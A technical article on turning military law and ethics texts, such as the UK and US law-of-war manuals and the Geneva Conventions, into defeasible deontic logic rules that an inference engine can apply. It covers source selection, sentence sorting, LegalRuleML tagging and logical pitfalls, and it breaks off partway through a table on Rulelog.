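# Turning Military Law and Ethics Codes into Formal Rules a Machine Can Reason With

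## What the source documents are and what it means to formalize them

Armed forces write down what their members must, may and must not do. Formalizing such a text means rewriting it in a logical language, with exact rules of inference, so that a computer can work out what the text requires in a particular case. Most of the material comes from the law of war, the international law on conduct in armed conflict.

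A small example shows the whole procedure. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aide Memoire on the Law of Armed Conflict*, an eight-page booklet for deployed personnel, lists people whom the reader must not attack. Among them are enemy combatants who have surrendered. As a formal rule, that line becomes:

```
r1:  enemy_combatant(x), surrendered(x)  ⇒  [F] attack(x)
```

In words: if x is an enemy combatant and x has surrendered, then the reader must not attack x. Now give a program two facts about a particular person, k:

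```
enemy_combatant(k)
surrendered(k)
```

The program puts k in the place of x, finds both conditions satisfied, and derives the conclusion:

```
[F] attack(k)
```

A person or another system has to supply the two facts, so the computer doesn't need to be able to recognize a surrender. If the second fact is missing, the program derives no prohibition from this one rule, r1, but that does not mean an attack is permitted.

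The booklet's line is a norm, a statement that something is obligatory, forbidden or permitted for someone under some condition. The [F] marks it as a prohibition. The same booklet contains obligations (care for the wounded, including enemy wounded, in order of medical priority) and permissions (medical personnel may carry small arms to defend themselves and their patients), which formal rules mark with [O] and [P]. The notation belongs to defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logic is used to reason about obligation, prohibition and permission, and "defeasible" means that a rule's conclusion holds unless a stronger applicable rule opposes it. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of a rule: a label, a list of premises, an arrow and one conclusion.

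Terms such as `surrendered(x)` are predicates, formal names for a property or a relation. The rule base is the full set of rules, definitions and priorities. The inference engine is the program that combines rules with facts to derive conclusions, and it stays the same whatever the rules are about. A knowledge engineer writes and debugs the rule base, usually with a lawyer or an officer.

Even r1 is a simplification, because it omits conditions in the treaty provision behind the booklet's line. The treaty protects the surrendering person only as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. A knowledge engineer working from the treaty would include those conditions, but one working from the booklet alone would have no reason to, so the choice of document affects the rule.

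### Treaties, manuals, orders and booklets

A treaty is a written agreement between states. The UK government's *The UK and international humanitarian law* names treaties as one of the two main sources of the law of war; the other is custom, meaning general practice that states accept as law. The central treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their two Additional Protocols of 1977. (Official documents also use the names "law of armed conflict" and "international humanitarian law". The three mostly mean the same thing, though some lawyers take the last more narrowly and leave out the law of neutrality.)

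A national manual explains one state's understanding of treaty and customary law to its own forces. Britain's is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Joint Service Manual of the Law of Armed Conflict (JSP 383)* (2011), a reference work for service members and officials. The US Department of Defense's manual is far longer, at approximately 1,200 pages according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*. The department's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* calls it "authoritative legal guidance" for department personnel, but that authority does not extend beyond the department. The *Read-Ahead Packet Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), a course reader that reprints the manual's chapter on principles, warns students that the manual reflects the department's views, not an international consensus, and does not replace the primary sources. A rule base built from the US manual would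 therefore encode one government's reading of the law.

Rules of engagement are orders in which a military authority tells its forces when and how they may use force, within the limits of the law of war. These rules can change from one mission to the next. Britain keeps its national rules in JSP 398, which is separate from its law-of-war manual. The UK Ministry of Defence (2018) lists both manuals in its doctrine on legal support.

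The soldier's guide is the shortest kind of document and the easiest to translate. British personnel receive theirs on mobilization, and much of it is already written as lists under "You MUST" and "You MUST NOT". But one item under "MUST" is to comply with the rules of engagement for the mission. Encoding that item as a single predicate, such as `complies_with_roe(x)`, would be correct but useless, because the engine could not determine whether anyone had complied. The knowledge engineer also has to encode the rules of engagement themselves.

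### The four principles

Behind the specific rules stand a few general principles. The UK government gives four.

Military necessity allows only the degree and kind of force needed to achieve the legitimate purpose of the conflict, which is the enemy's complete or partial submission as early as possible and with the least loss of life and resources. The force must also be of a kind that the law of war does not otherwise prohibit. Humanity rules out suffering, injury and destruction beyond what that purpose requires. Distinction requires forces to distinguish clearly between armed forces and civilians, and between objects they may attack and objects they may not. Proportionality requires that the losses from a military action not be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker expects.

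Counting four principles is a convention. Reputable sources list as few as two and as many as six, according to an article at Just Security, an online law and policy forum. The current American manual starts from necessity, humanity and honor, and treats proportionality and distinction as based on them. The four British principles are enough to follow the work on formal rules, since most of the difficult cases depend on one of them.

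Principles are harder to formalize than rules. The American manual acknowledges that they are less specific, so readers may disagree about how a principle applies to a given situation. Rule r1 is easy to write. "Losses should not be excessive" has the grammar of a rule, but someone must decide what counts as "excessive" before a reasoning engine can use it.

According to a chapter reprinted in the *Read-Ahead Packet Law of Armed Conflict*, states already took military needs into account when they wrote the prohibitions. Necessity therefore enters a rule base only where a specific norm mentions it, as in the norm that a state may intern protected persons only if its security makes this absolutely necessary. It would be a mistake to encode necessity as a general exception that defeats any prohibition when the stakes are high enough. German doctrine from the late nineteenth century to the Second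 World War held roughly that view, and the war crimes tribunals rejected it.

### The British Nationality Act as a program

Much of this work follows a civilian model. The idea of putting legal texts into symbolic logic dates back at least to the American lawyer Layman Allen in 1957, and a project at Imperial College London put it into practice. In July and August 1983, Fariba Sadri, a student there, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic without expert legal help. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) puts the result at about 500 rules. *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming* (Tiscornia, 1995) describes the project as one of the first and best known of its kind.

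The Act's first clause makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if, at the time of birth, the father or mother is a citizen or has settled in the country. The birth must fall on or after the day the Act took effect. A first version of half of that clause, in the notation used above but without the deontic marks, looks like this:

```
citizen(x)  if  born_in_uk(x), born_on(x, d), on_or_after_start(d),
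                parent(z, x), citizen_on(z, d)
```

A second rule covers the parent who has merely settled. The team ran the rules in Prolog, a programming language based on a restricted form of logic. Prolog works backwards from a conclusion, trying to prove each of its conditions by finding another rule that has that condition as its conclusion. It repeats this until it reaches a condition that no rule covers, then prompts the user for the answer.

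Sergot and colleagues print a sample session in which the user asks whether a boy called Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984. The user enters that Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983. When the program prompts for the father's name, the user types "why", and the program displays the chain of rules that makes the father relevant. The user then names the father, William, and answers a series of questions about William's own status. The program gives the answer, yes, and the section of the Act it rests on. Typing "how" displays the rule and the established facts behind the answer. A legal adviser checking a machine's conclusion about a target would want similar commands.

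Writing the rules took trial and error. A later subsection applies only to people who did not become citizens under the first two, so the rules had to record the section under which each person qualified. Another section allows a child to become legitimate when the parents marry. Since a man counted as the father of his legitimate children only, "parent of" now depended on the date, and every rule that mentioned parents had to change. Once there were hundreds of rules, how easy they were to change depended largely on luck in the early choice of predicates. For vague phrases such as "good character", the team chose the simplest approach. The program assumes that the phrase applies and adds it to the answer as a condition, so that Peter is a citizen *if* he is of good character.

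The word "not" caused a deeper problem. The program treats "not Q" as true whenever every attempt to show Q fails, which is called negation as failure. This is sensible for exceptions, because the general rule should stand if nobody can show that an exception applies. It goes wrong for a newborn found abandoned in the UK. The Act presumes that such an infant was born there to a qualifying parent, unless someone shows the contrary. If the parents are unknown, the program cannot show that either qualifies, so it treats neither as qualifying, and the infant loses the citizenship that Parliament meant to give. The team got round the problem by having the program ask the user the negative question directly.

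The law of war contains a similar presumption. According to the US Department of Defense, the 2023 update of the American manual describes a legal duty to presume that persons and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. An engine that treated anyone not shown to be a civilian as a non-civilian would reverse that presumption.

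The precedent carries over only partly. Sergot and colleagues picked the Act because it was fairly self-contained and, in 1983, had no case law yet. They tested the program on a limited number of real and hypothetical people, and said they were not trying to simulate legal reasoning as a whole. The Act also mostly defines who counts as a citizen, whereas r1 prohibits an action, and nothing in the citizenship rules corresponds to the [F]. The project did show that a student could turn a long statute into working rules in two months, and that the rules could stay close enough to the text for a reader to compare them.

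Logics for governing machines came later. In the mid-2000s, Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute proposed robots that act only when they can prove, in a deontic logic, that the action is permissible. Work on military rules for robots dates from about 2007, when the roboticist Ronald Arkin described a design for an "ethical governor" for armed robots.

### Advising a person, checking a plan, limiting a machine

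The same rule base can serve quite different purposes, and the purpose decides how much damage an error does.

The citizenship program advised a person. In *Teaching AI What it Should and Shouldn't Do* (2024), from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the manager of a research programme describes a system for banking rules that did the same. A compliance officer could enter a proposed transaction between two banks and get back a verdict of permitted or prohibited, with a plain-language proof citing the regulations. A person who gets such advice can read the proof, notice that a fact is wrong, and overrule the answer.

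The rules can also be applied earlier, to check a plan before anyone carries it out. DARPA lists operations planning among the possible uses and quotes a Marine colonel who can imagine letting an AI draft orders, provided that it stays within the legal and ethical limits the commander has set. Some of the facts needed to check a plan are predictions, such as where civilians will be on a given day or which road a convoy will take. But the staff still has time to revise the plan.

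In the third use, limiting what a machine does, that margin shrinks or disappears. Sergot and colleagues note that when no other rule settles a condition, the engine can look it up in stored data, compute it, ask the user or refer it to an expert. A machine acting alone in the field is mostly limited to the first two. It has to establish `surrendered(k)` from sensors and a classifier, and if the classifier misses a man's raised hands, r1 won't protect him even if the rule itself is correct.

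### Explicit rules and learned models

Most current AI systems contain no rule base. A large language model, as Horner and colleagues describe it, learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to predict the most likely continuation of its input. Asked whether a soldier may shoot an enemy who has surrendered, it will very probably answer no, because that norm appears often in its training text. But it contains no rule r1 that a lawyer could read, correct or delete. The reasons it gives are also generated text, and they may not match whatever produced the answer. Its answers are also less repeatable. Horner and colleagues used the least random setting and fixed the random seed where they could, but still got different outputs from the same input. An inference engine with fixed rules and facts gives the same answer every time, and its explanation is the derivation that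 produced the answer.

The learned model is better at handling situations as people describe them. If someone radios that two men have come out of a building with their hands up, a language model can take the message as it is, but r1 can't be applied until somebody translates the message into predicates.

An explicit rule can still be wrong. Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022), in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, call the formalization of legal norms one of the most traditional goals of their field, but still count how to get from text to formula among its unsolved problems. In the same volume, engineers at the German Aerospace Center report on formalizing part of Germany's road traffic law for automated cars. Their central difficulty, which they call the congruence problem, was whether the system's interpretation of a rule means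 the same as the law's. An engine will apply a mistranslated rule as consistently as a correct one, but because the rule is explicit, a reviewer can find the mistake in a particular line.

Since about 2023, researchers have been trying to use language models to produce the explicit rules. The model drafts a formal version of the legal text, people check the draft, and an ordinary inference engine does the reasoning. Horner and colleagues tried the drafting step on an Australian consumer code for telecommunications, and DARPA's CODORD programme aims to automate such translation for military and civilian use. The approach is attractive mainly because it could save time. Experienced coders formalize four to five pages a day by hand, so the American manual would take one person about a year.

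## Choosing the sources and finding the rules in them

Before encoding anything, the team has to decide which documents to use and which sentences in them are rules. These are mostly legal decisions. Mistakes here are hard to spot later, because the engine derives logically valid conclusions from whatever rules it is given.

### The American documents

The longest American source is the Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* (2015), written for personnel who implement the law of war and carry out operations. Newton, in *Framing Thoughts on the DoD Law of War Manual and this Commentary*, calls it "a watershed document" that took form over nearly three decades. A team needs to read its footnotes, because they sometimes limit how to read the sentences they are attached to. The department revised the manual in May and December 2016 and again in July 2023. Penn Libraries catalogues the latest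 of these editions as "June 2015 (Updated July 2023)", and a project starting now should check the department's website for anything newer. The manual does not necessarily reflect the views of the rest of the US government, and the department may change its interpretation.

*The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Land Warfare* (U.S. Army and Marine Corps, 2019), or Field Manual (FM) 6-27, is for commanders and judge advocates, the services' own lawyers. The Army released it to help soldiers better understand the rules of war, according to *Army updates Law of Land Warfare doctrine to increase guidance, clarity* (Lacdan, 2020). It often describes legal concepts in general terms for non-lawyers. Where the handbook differs from the department's manual or a binding treaty provision, the manual or treaty takes precedence.

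*The Soldier's Guide* (FM 7-21.13) is an Army handbook for individual soldiers, published in February 2004. The machine ethics paper *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, cites it on the purpose of rules of engagement. Because the handbook is more than twenty years old, anyone who wants to encode it should first ask the Army Publishing Directorate whether it is still in force.

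The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued the standing rules of engagement in 2005 as default orders for US forces, and commanders add measures for particular missions. Much of the document is secret. A rule base built from public sources can therefore be used to check whether the law of war allows an attack, but not whether a soldier's orders allow it.

### One rule in five versions

The United States is bound by the Geneva Conventions but not by Additional Protocol I, because it never ratified the protocol. Another 177 states did, including Britain. In practice, this affects, for example, the rule on what an attacker must do when a target might be civilian. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts compare the versions of this rule in an article for the Lieber Institute.

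| Source | When the rule applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 50(1) | There is doubt whether a person is a civilian | Consider the person a civilian |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 52(3) | There is doubt whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is in military use | Presume that it is not |
| British manual | There is "substantial doubt" | Apply the protocol's rule |
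| American manual, 2015 to July 2023 | No such rule | No presumption, but no attacks on civilians on merely speculative grounds |
| American manual since July 2023 | Always | Presume protection unless the available information indicates a military objective |

The two treaty articles use different verbs on purpose. In the article on persons, the drafters replaced "presumed" with "considered" to avoid confusion with another presumption, under which certain captured fighters count as prisoners of war until a tribunal decides their status. If a knowledge engineer used one predicate for both articles, say `presumed_civilian(x)`, the formal rules would lose that distinction. The 2023 American wording has no condition of doubt, so on Nasu and Watts's reading it goes further than the treaty, which the United States declined to join.

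Lawyers disagree about which American version was right. Just Security's *Clear Error in the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* attributed the earlier position to "fundamental legal errors", including improper citation. Nasu and Watts think the department had convincing reasons for that position, and they regard the presumption's status in customary law as unsettled. A rule base can't resolve this dispute, but it can record whose reading each rule is, so that British and American officers each get an answer based on their own government's position.

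One label for a whole treaty is too coarse. The United States categorically rejects some provisions of Additional Protocol I, but the U.S. Army and Marine Corps state that the country applies the principles of Article 75, on the treatment of detainees, in international armed conflicts out of a sense of legal obligation. In their handbook, they put the word "consider" before citations to the protocol to mark them as relevant but not necessarily binding. The knowledge engineer should carry that marking over to the rules.

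Policy rules need their own label as well. Some rules of the law of war apply only in conflicts between states, but Pentagon policy requires American forces to comply with the law of war in all military operations, however the conflict is characterized. The engine therefore has to exclude policy rules when determining whether an act was illegal, but include them when determining whether an American soldier may do it. These labels also help determine the superiority relation, the list of which rule prevails when two applicable rules conflict.

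### Sorting the sentences

Much of a manual isn't rules. A practical sorting has five kinds of sentence:

- Norms oblige, forbid or permit something.
- Definitions become constitutive rules, which say what counts as what, such as who counts as a combatant.
- Explanations give reasons or background.
- Examples illustrate a norm or a definition.
- Exhortations encourage people without requiring anything definite.

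Norms and definitions go into the rule base. Explanations help the knowledge engineer choose predicates, and examples can later serve as test cases. Exhortations and material such as the Army Values mostly stay out.

The verb in a provision is a useful but unreliable clue to what kind of rule it states. Common Article 3, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions, sets minimum standards for conflicts that are not between states. People who take no active part in the fighting "shall in all circumstances be treated humanely", which is an obligation on each party. A humanitarian body such as the Red Cross "may offer its services", which is a permission. The parties "should further endeavour" to bring other parts of the Convention into force by special agreement. This is closer to an exhortation, since it would be hard to prove that a party had not endeavoured enough.

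The article then provides that applying it "shall not affect the legal status" of the parties. This sentence determines a legal effect and doesn't oblige anyone to do anything. A government that treats captured rebels humanely doesn't thereby change their group's legal status. The sentence is therefore a constitutive rule, and a program that turned every "shall" into [O] and every "shall not" into [F] would misread it as a prohibition.

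"May" is worse because it has several meanings. The old text of section 5.4.3.2 of the American manual, on doubtful targets, used it in two senses within a few lines. It said that attacks "may not" be directed against civilians on speculative grounds, which is a prohibition, and that fighters without combatant status "may seek to take advantage" of a presumption, which is a prediction about the enemy. The 2023 edition adds a third use in its list of what feasible precautions "may include", which a commentator welcomes in a post for the Lieber Institute. There the word introduces examples, and someone who read it as a permission would make the precautions optional.

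"Must" causes less trouble. The current version of section 5.4.3.2 depends on one "must", and sorting it gives the following:

| Sentence, in short | Kind | What the knowledge engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| Decide in good faith, on the information available at the time | Norm | Encodes an obligation; "good faith" needs separate treatment as a vague term |
| Act consistently with the duty to take feasible precautions | Reference to another norm | Links to the section on precautions instead of encoding the duty twice |
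| Commanders "must presume" that persons and objects are protected, unless the information indicates otherwise | Norm with an exception | Encodes an obligation and its exception |
| The presumption is "the starting point" for military judgment | Explanation | Leaves it out |
| Footnote: the presumption "should not be misunderstood" as bringing in courtroom rules of evidence | Explanation | Encodes no duty, but keeps formal burdens of proof out of the rule |

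The "should" in the footnote is advice to the reader about interpretation. It gives a commander nothing to do, but it still affects the encoding. The main obligation, without its exception, looks like this:

```
r2:  decision_maker(c), possible_target(x)  ⇒  [O] presume_protected(c, x)
```

Text for soldiers is easier to sort. The handbook includes ten Soldier's Rules, which Army and Marine judge advocates wrote for training, and all of them are plain commands. "Do not harm enemies who surrender" is nearly the same as r1 from the British booklet. The next sentence contains two obligations, to disarm these enemies and to turn them over to superiors. "Fight only enemy combatants" forbids fighting anyone else, although it is worded like an order to fight. "Do your best to prevent violations of the law of war" is a borderline case because it sets no minimum level of effort. The list contains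 no definitions, so the knowledge engineer has to find out elsewhere who counts as a combatant.

### Encoding a summary in place of the law

The ten rules are convenient to encode, but they don't fully match the law. They are sometimes stricter than the law, as the U.S. Army and Marine Corps acknowledge. If a civilian opens fire on a patrol, the law of war permits the patrol to fire back, because civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. An engine that contained only the rule "Fight only enemy combatants" would forbid the patrol from firing back. The rules are also too lax in places. They forbid killing or torturing detainees, but Common Article 3 also forbids humiliating and degrading treatment. From the ten rules alone, the engine would derive no prohibition on parading a prisoner naked.

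A summary can also contain a mistake. In the August 2019 release of the handbook, a table of principles describes military necessity as justifying all measures needed to defeat the enemy quickly and efficiently "that are prohibited by the law of armed conflict". The word "not" is missing, though it appears in a copy of the table at LSU Law, *Application of basic Law of Armed Combat (LOAC) principles*. A human reader would probably supply the word without noticing, but a program that took the sentence literally would permit the measures that the law forbids.

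The summary of proportionality in Arkin and colleagues has a subtler problem, which is that it gives a different test from the American handbook. They take their list of principles from a teaching text, the *Law of War Workshop Deskbook* (Bill, Corn and colleagues, 2000), and describe proportionality as avoiding more force than the military objective requires. Under the rule in the American handbook, an attacker weighs the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects against the expected military advantage. The two tests can give opposite answers. If a pilot drops three times the necessary bombs on a tank column in an empty desert, the attack fails the test of minimum force but is not disproportionate under the handbook's rule, because no civilians are there. Dropping one small bomb, the least that will work, on a supply truck beside a full school passes the test of minimum force but may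 well be disproportionate.

Arkin and colleagues offer their list as an overview and refer readers to Arkin's 2009 book for the detailed laws, but a knowledge engineer who started from the list would encode the wrong comparison. Teaching texts are generally a risky starting point. In one edition of its *Law of Armed Conflict Deskbook*, The Judge Advocate General's Legal Center and School says readers may properly cite the book only to show how the school teaches its students.

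Summaries of the law are still useful starting points. Ney (2020), in *Brief Overview of the Law of War*, condenses the American manual for all Pentagon personnel and gives references to it. A knowledge engineer can follow those references and encode the original passages.

### Keeping each rule tied to its text

The same habit applies to the rule base. Each rule should carry a source tag that identifies the passage behind it, the edition and the authority. For r2 the tag might read:

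```
source:      Law of War Manual, section 5.4.3.2, second paragraph
edition:     June 2015, updated July 2023
authority:   US Department of Defense
addressees:  department personnel
status:      law, as the department interprets it
in force:    from 31 July 2023
```

The tag lets the engine cite the paragraph behind an answer, as the British citizenship program did. The team can also use the tag to find which rules to recheck when a document changes. After the 2023 revision, for example, a search for section 5.4.3.2 would have found every rule that came directly from the old text.

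It would have missed rules that came from the manual through other documents. The 2019 handbook names the December 2016 edition of the manual as authoritative, and Ney's 2020 overview also draws on that edition. Any rule about doubtful targets taken from either document may rest on a position the department has since abandoned. The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCTP 11-10C* (2019) listing still marks the handbook "Current", so the date of a document's last revision is not enough. The tag for a rule from a secondary document should also record which edition of the primary document was used.

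Old rules should stay in the rule base with an end date. A lawyer reviewing a strike from 2022 needs the American position as it stood then, and would get a misleading answer from the current version.

All of this is easier if the rule base is organized like the text. Trevor Bench-Capon and Frans Coenen argued for this in 1992 and called it isomorphism, a clear correspondence between parts of the source documents and parts of the rule base. The engineer represents each document separately and preserves its structure and cross-references, so each section of the manual has its own block of rules. This suits the way the manual changes. According to the Department of Defense, its first revision in 2016 substantially rewrote the section on journalists and made only minor updates elsewhere.

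A faithful copy of a manual's structure can be clumsy to reason with, because long manuals are repetitive and may put an exception several chapters away from its rule. Even with isomorphism, some changes affect more than one block. The British team had to revise every rule that mentioned parents because of a section on legitimacy.

The opposite approach is to reorganize the law by its concepts. In the volume edited by Borges and colleagues, Ha-Thanh Nguyen and co-workers sort inheritance law under headings such as the people involved, their rights and duties, and the property, then convert the result into a tree of yes-or-no questions. They argue that lawyers can draw and read such trees more easily than logical formulas, and their trees for Vietnamese and Chinese law are similar enough to compare. But a sentence in the legal code no longer has one obvious place in the tree. Isomorphism seems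 the better default for the law of war, because several governments' texts have to stay separate and any of them may change.

LegalRuleML is a standard file format for storing rules with this kind of information. OASIS, a standards body, approved version 1.0 in 2021. It is based on XML, a widely used way of labelling the parts of a document, and it keeps the rules apart from the facts about where they came from. In simplified form, this entry connects r2 to its source:

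```
<lrml:Association>
  <lrml:appliesSource keyref="#manual-2023-sec-5.4.3.2"/>
  <lrml:toTarget keyref="#r2"/>
</lrml:Association>
```

Other entries record the authority, the jurisdiction and the period in which a rule is in force. The format also has separate labels for norms and constitutive rules, so the file preserves how the sentences were sorted. Where lawyers read a passage differently, a knowledge engineer can store the readings as alternatives, each with its own authority. That would suit the disputed presumption of civilian status.

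LegalRuleML is only a format, so another program has to convert the file into a logic that an inference engine can run. A file can also be valid even if a rule in it doesn't match its source. Someone could copy the handbook's line on necessity, tag it with the right table and edition, and still leave the "not" out of the formal rule. A reviewer has to read the source to catch that error.

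## Choosing a logical language

A LegalRuleML file can store a norm, but an inference engine also needs a logic, which determines what conclusions follow from given premises. Several logics are available, but the best-known one fails for a type of norm that is essential to the law of war.

### What military norms demand

Most military rules have exceptions. A soldier may attack an enemy combatant, but not one who has surrendered, unless that person then opens fire. People also break rules, and the law has to regulate what they do next. A unit that has unlawfully set up a mortar in a hospital must not keep flying the red cross over it. Orders come from people with different authority, so a colonel can permit things that a captain can't. Norms also start and stop applying, as when an order lapses at midnight. A legal adviser has to be able to read the reasons for the machine's answer before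 anyone acts on it.

The call for proposals for the CODORD programme, DARPA's *Human-AI Communication for Deontic Reasoning Devops (CODORD)*, contains a similar list. Each team may pick its own language, but the language has to meet four requirements:

- It can express, concisely, what several agents believe, intend, must do and may do, and it has rules with exceptions and priorities.
- It scales. Computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, even in the worst case, and when a fact changes the engine recomputes only what depends on it.
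- It gives a full proof for every answer, in a form that people without training in logic can follow.
- It comes with open-source software of commercial quality.

Time is missing from DARPA's list, though a rule base for operations will need it.

### Standard deontic logic and Chisholm's paradox

The best-known system is standard deontic logic. It has one basic operator, O, where O p means that p is obligatory. The other two operators follow from it, with ¬ for "not":

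```
F p  =  O ¬p        (p is forbidden)
P p  =  ¬O ¬p       (p is permitted)
```

O p is true if p holds in every ideal situation, meaning every situation in which all the norms are satisfied. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, give its two characteristic axioms:

```
K:  O(p → q) → (O p → O q)
D:  ¬(O p ∧ O ¬p)
```

Under axiom K, if it is obligatory that p implies q, and p is obligatory (O p), then q is obligatory. Under axiom D, obligations can't conflict. No axiom lets us infer p from O p, because people sometimes break rules.

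Axiom D, which rules out conflicting obligations, is awkward for modelling military orders. Suppose a captain orders a lieutenant to hold a bridge and a major orders him to leave it. If the knowledge engineer enters both orders as obligations, the rule base contradicts itself, and the logic provides no way to give the major's order priority.

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm found a worse problem in 1963. It concerns contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise when someone violates another obligation. The version of his puzzle below uses the hospital instead of his own example, with norms simplified from the law on the red cross emblem. In it, m stands for "there is a mortar in the hospital" and e for "the hospital displays the emblem".

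| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| 1. There ought not to be a mortar in the hospital. | O ¬m |
| 2. It ought to be that, if there is no mortar, the hospital displays the emblem. | O(¬m → e) |
| 3. If there is a mortar, the hospital ought not to display the emblem. | m → O ¬e |
| 4. There is a mortar. | m |

In English the four sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. In standard deontic logic, sentences 1 and 2 imply O e (the hospital must display the emblem) by axiom K, while sentences 3 and 4 imply O ¬e (it must not display the emblem). Axiom D rules out having both obligations, so the four sentences contradict each other. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the engine could then prove that soldiers may shoot prisoners.

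Rewriting the formulas doesn't help. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2014) compares three versions of the puzzle, using theft and punishment as the example, and tests them with the theorem prover Hyper. The version that corresponds to the table is inconsistent. Changing sentence 3 to O(m → ¬e) removes the contradiction, but the new formula already follows from sentence 1. O(m → e) also follows from sentence 1, so the norm about the misused emblem no longer has any content. If sentence 2 becomes ¬m → O e instead, it follows from sentence 4, which makes its condition false.

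A better fix is to change the operator. In dyadic deontic logic, O(p/q) means "p is obligatory, given q". The logician Lennart Åqvist's system E ranks situations from better to worse, and O(p/q) is true if p holds in all the best situations in which q holds. The best situations overall have an emblem and no mortar, while the best situations with a mortar have no emblem, so all four sentences can be true together. According to *Dyadic obligations* (2024), logicians recognized this framework early as a landmark because it handles both contrary-to-duty obligations and obligations with exceptions.

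E has a practical drawback. A hospital commander deciding what to do needs to know whether there is an unconditional duty to take the emblem down, but in E that duty doesn't follow from O(¬e/m) and the fact that a mortar is there. Deriving it requires the stronger premise that the mortar's presence is settled.

### Defeasible deontic logic

The notation of rule r1 comes from defeasible deontic logic, which uses explicit rules and doesn't rank situations. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) defines a set of norms as facts, rules and a superiority relation, written >. Some rules establish obligations and others permissions. A third kind, called a defeater, can block a conclusion but can't establish one. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, so `[F] attack(x)` is the same as `[O] ¬attack(x)`.

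The law on attacking combatants, still simplified, needs r1 and two permissions:

```
r3:  enemy_combatant(x)                                   ⇒  [P] attack(x)
r1:  enemy_combatant(x), surrendered(x)                   ⇒  [F] attack(x)
r4:  enemy_combatant(x), surrendered(x), hostile_act(x)   ⇒  [P] attack(x)

r1 > r3,   r4 > r1
```

To prove a conclusion, the engine looks for an applicable rule that supports it, meaning one whose premises all hold. It must then discard every rule for the opposite conclusion, by showing that a premise fails, or defeat it with a stronger applicable rule. Horner and colleagues compare this to an argument with counterarguments.

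Suppose the facts are that k is an enemy combatant and has surrendered, and the query is whether attacking k is forbidden.

1. Rule r1 supports the prohibition, and both its premises are facts.
2. Rule r4 opposes it, but `hostile_act(k)` is not a fact. The engine discards r4.
3. Rule r3 also opposes it and does apply. Since r1 > r3, r1 defeats it.

No opposing rule is left, so the engine derives `[F] attack(k)`. If k draws a pistol and someone adds `hostile_act(k)`, r4 applies too. No rule outranks r4, so the engine derives `[P] attack(k)` instead of the prohibition. It could even start this second proof from r3, which is weaker than r1, because an opposing rule can be defeated by another rule for the same conclusion, and r4 defeats r1.

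If the knowledge engineer forgets to enter r1 > r3, both rules apply to the surrendered k and neither is stronger, so the engine derives neither a prohibition nor a permission. Governatori and colleagues call an act weakly permitted if the engine can show that the opposite is not obligatory, and strongly permitted only if a permissive rule establishes it. Here, attacking k is weakly but not strongly permitted. A weapon that treated the absence of a prohibition as permission could therefore fire at a surrendered man because one line was missing. A rule base for the use of force should require strong permission.

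The hospital puzzle causes no trouble here:

```
r5:  hospital(h)                 ⇒  [F] mortar_at(h)
r6:  hospital(h)                 ⇒  [O] emblem(h)
r7:  hospital(h), mortar_at(h)   ⇒  [F] emblem(h)

r7 > r6
```

Given a hospital with a mortar in it, the engine derives that both the mortar and the emblem are forbidden. The prohibition in r5 can hold even when a fact contradicts it, and the two together are a violation. Governatori and colleagues prove that the logic never derives that something is both obligatory and forbidden, as long as the superiority relation has no cycles and the facts contain no conflicting duties or permissions.

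The answer also distinguishes overridden rules from broken ones. Once the mortar is there, r7 overrides r6, so nobody has broken r6, but somebody has broken r5. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) warns that a popular shortcut, letting the more specific rule win automatically, can interfere with this distinction. A program might treat the extra condition in r7 as an exception to r5 and miss a violation that an investigator would want to know about.

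The logic has one more device, the compensation operator ⊗. A rule with the conclusion a ⊗ b makes a obligatory, and if that obligation is violated, b becomes obligatory in its place. It suits orders that include a fallback:

```
r8:  on_patrol(x)  ⇒  [O] report_hourly(x) ⊗ report_on_regaining_contact(x)
```

A patrol that misses the hourly report but calls in as soon as its radio works has complied, though less well than one that reported on time. Governatori and colleagues give the example of an invoice that the customer must pay within seven days, or failing that with 5% interest, or failing that with 10%. A customer who pays the 10% is still within the contract, but would have broken two rules if the engineer had written the three duties as separate rules.

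Separate rules are the right choice for most of the law of war. Removing the emblem doesn't make the mortar lawful, but an engine using r5 ⊗ "remove the emblem" would report compliance once the emblem was removed.

Drawing every conclusion from a rule base takes time proportional to the number of rules plus the number of conditions and conclusions in them, which is about as fast as reasoning gets. But Governatori and colleagues prove this bound for rules without variables, so the engine first has to copy a rule such as r1 for each person it might concern. If there are a thousand people, a rule that mentions an attacker and a target has a million copies.

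### Rulelog and ErgoAI

r1 does not specify who issues the prohibition. Rulelog, the language behind the ErgoAI software, makes it easier to record who permits what. It has defeasible rules, and a technique called HiLog lets it treat a whole formula as an object inside another formula.

The example in Grosof (2024), in *Human-AI Communication for Deontic Reasoning Devops (CODORD)*, a set of slides for prospective bidders, is a revocable order. In it, Col. Smith permits Maj. Kinjay to air-drop equipment packages if operation Blue Falcon gets the go-ahead. Split into its parts, the formula on the slides reads:

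| Part of the formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `@!{order_91748115} @{default}` | A name and a tag for the rule, which the engine can use to compare it with opposing rules, such as a later revocation |
| `Permission[grantor->'Col. Smith', actor->'Maj. Kinjay',` | The colonel gives the major a permission |
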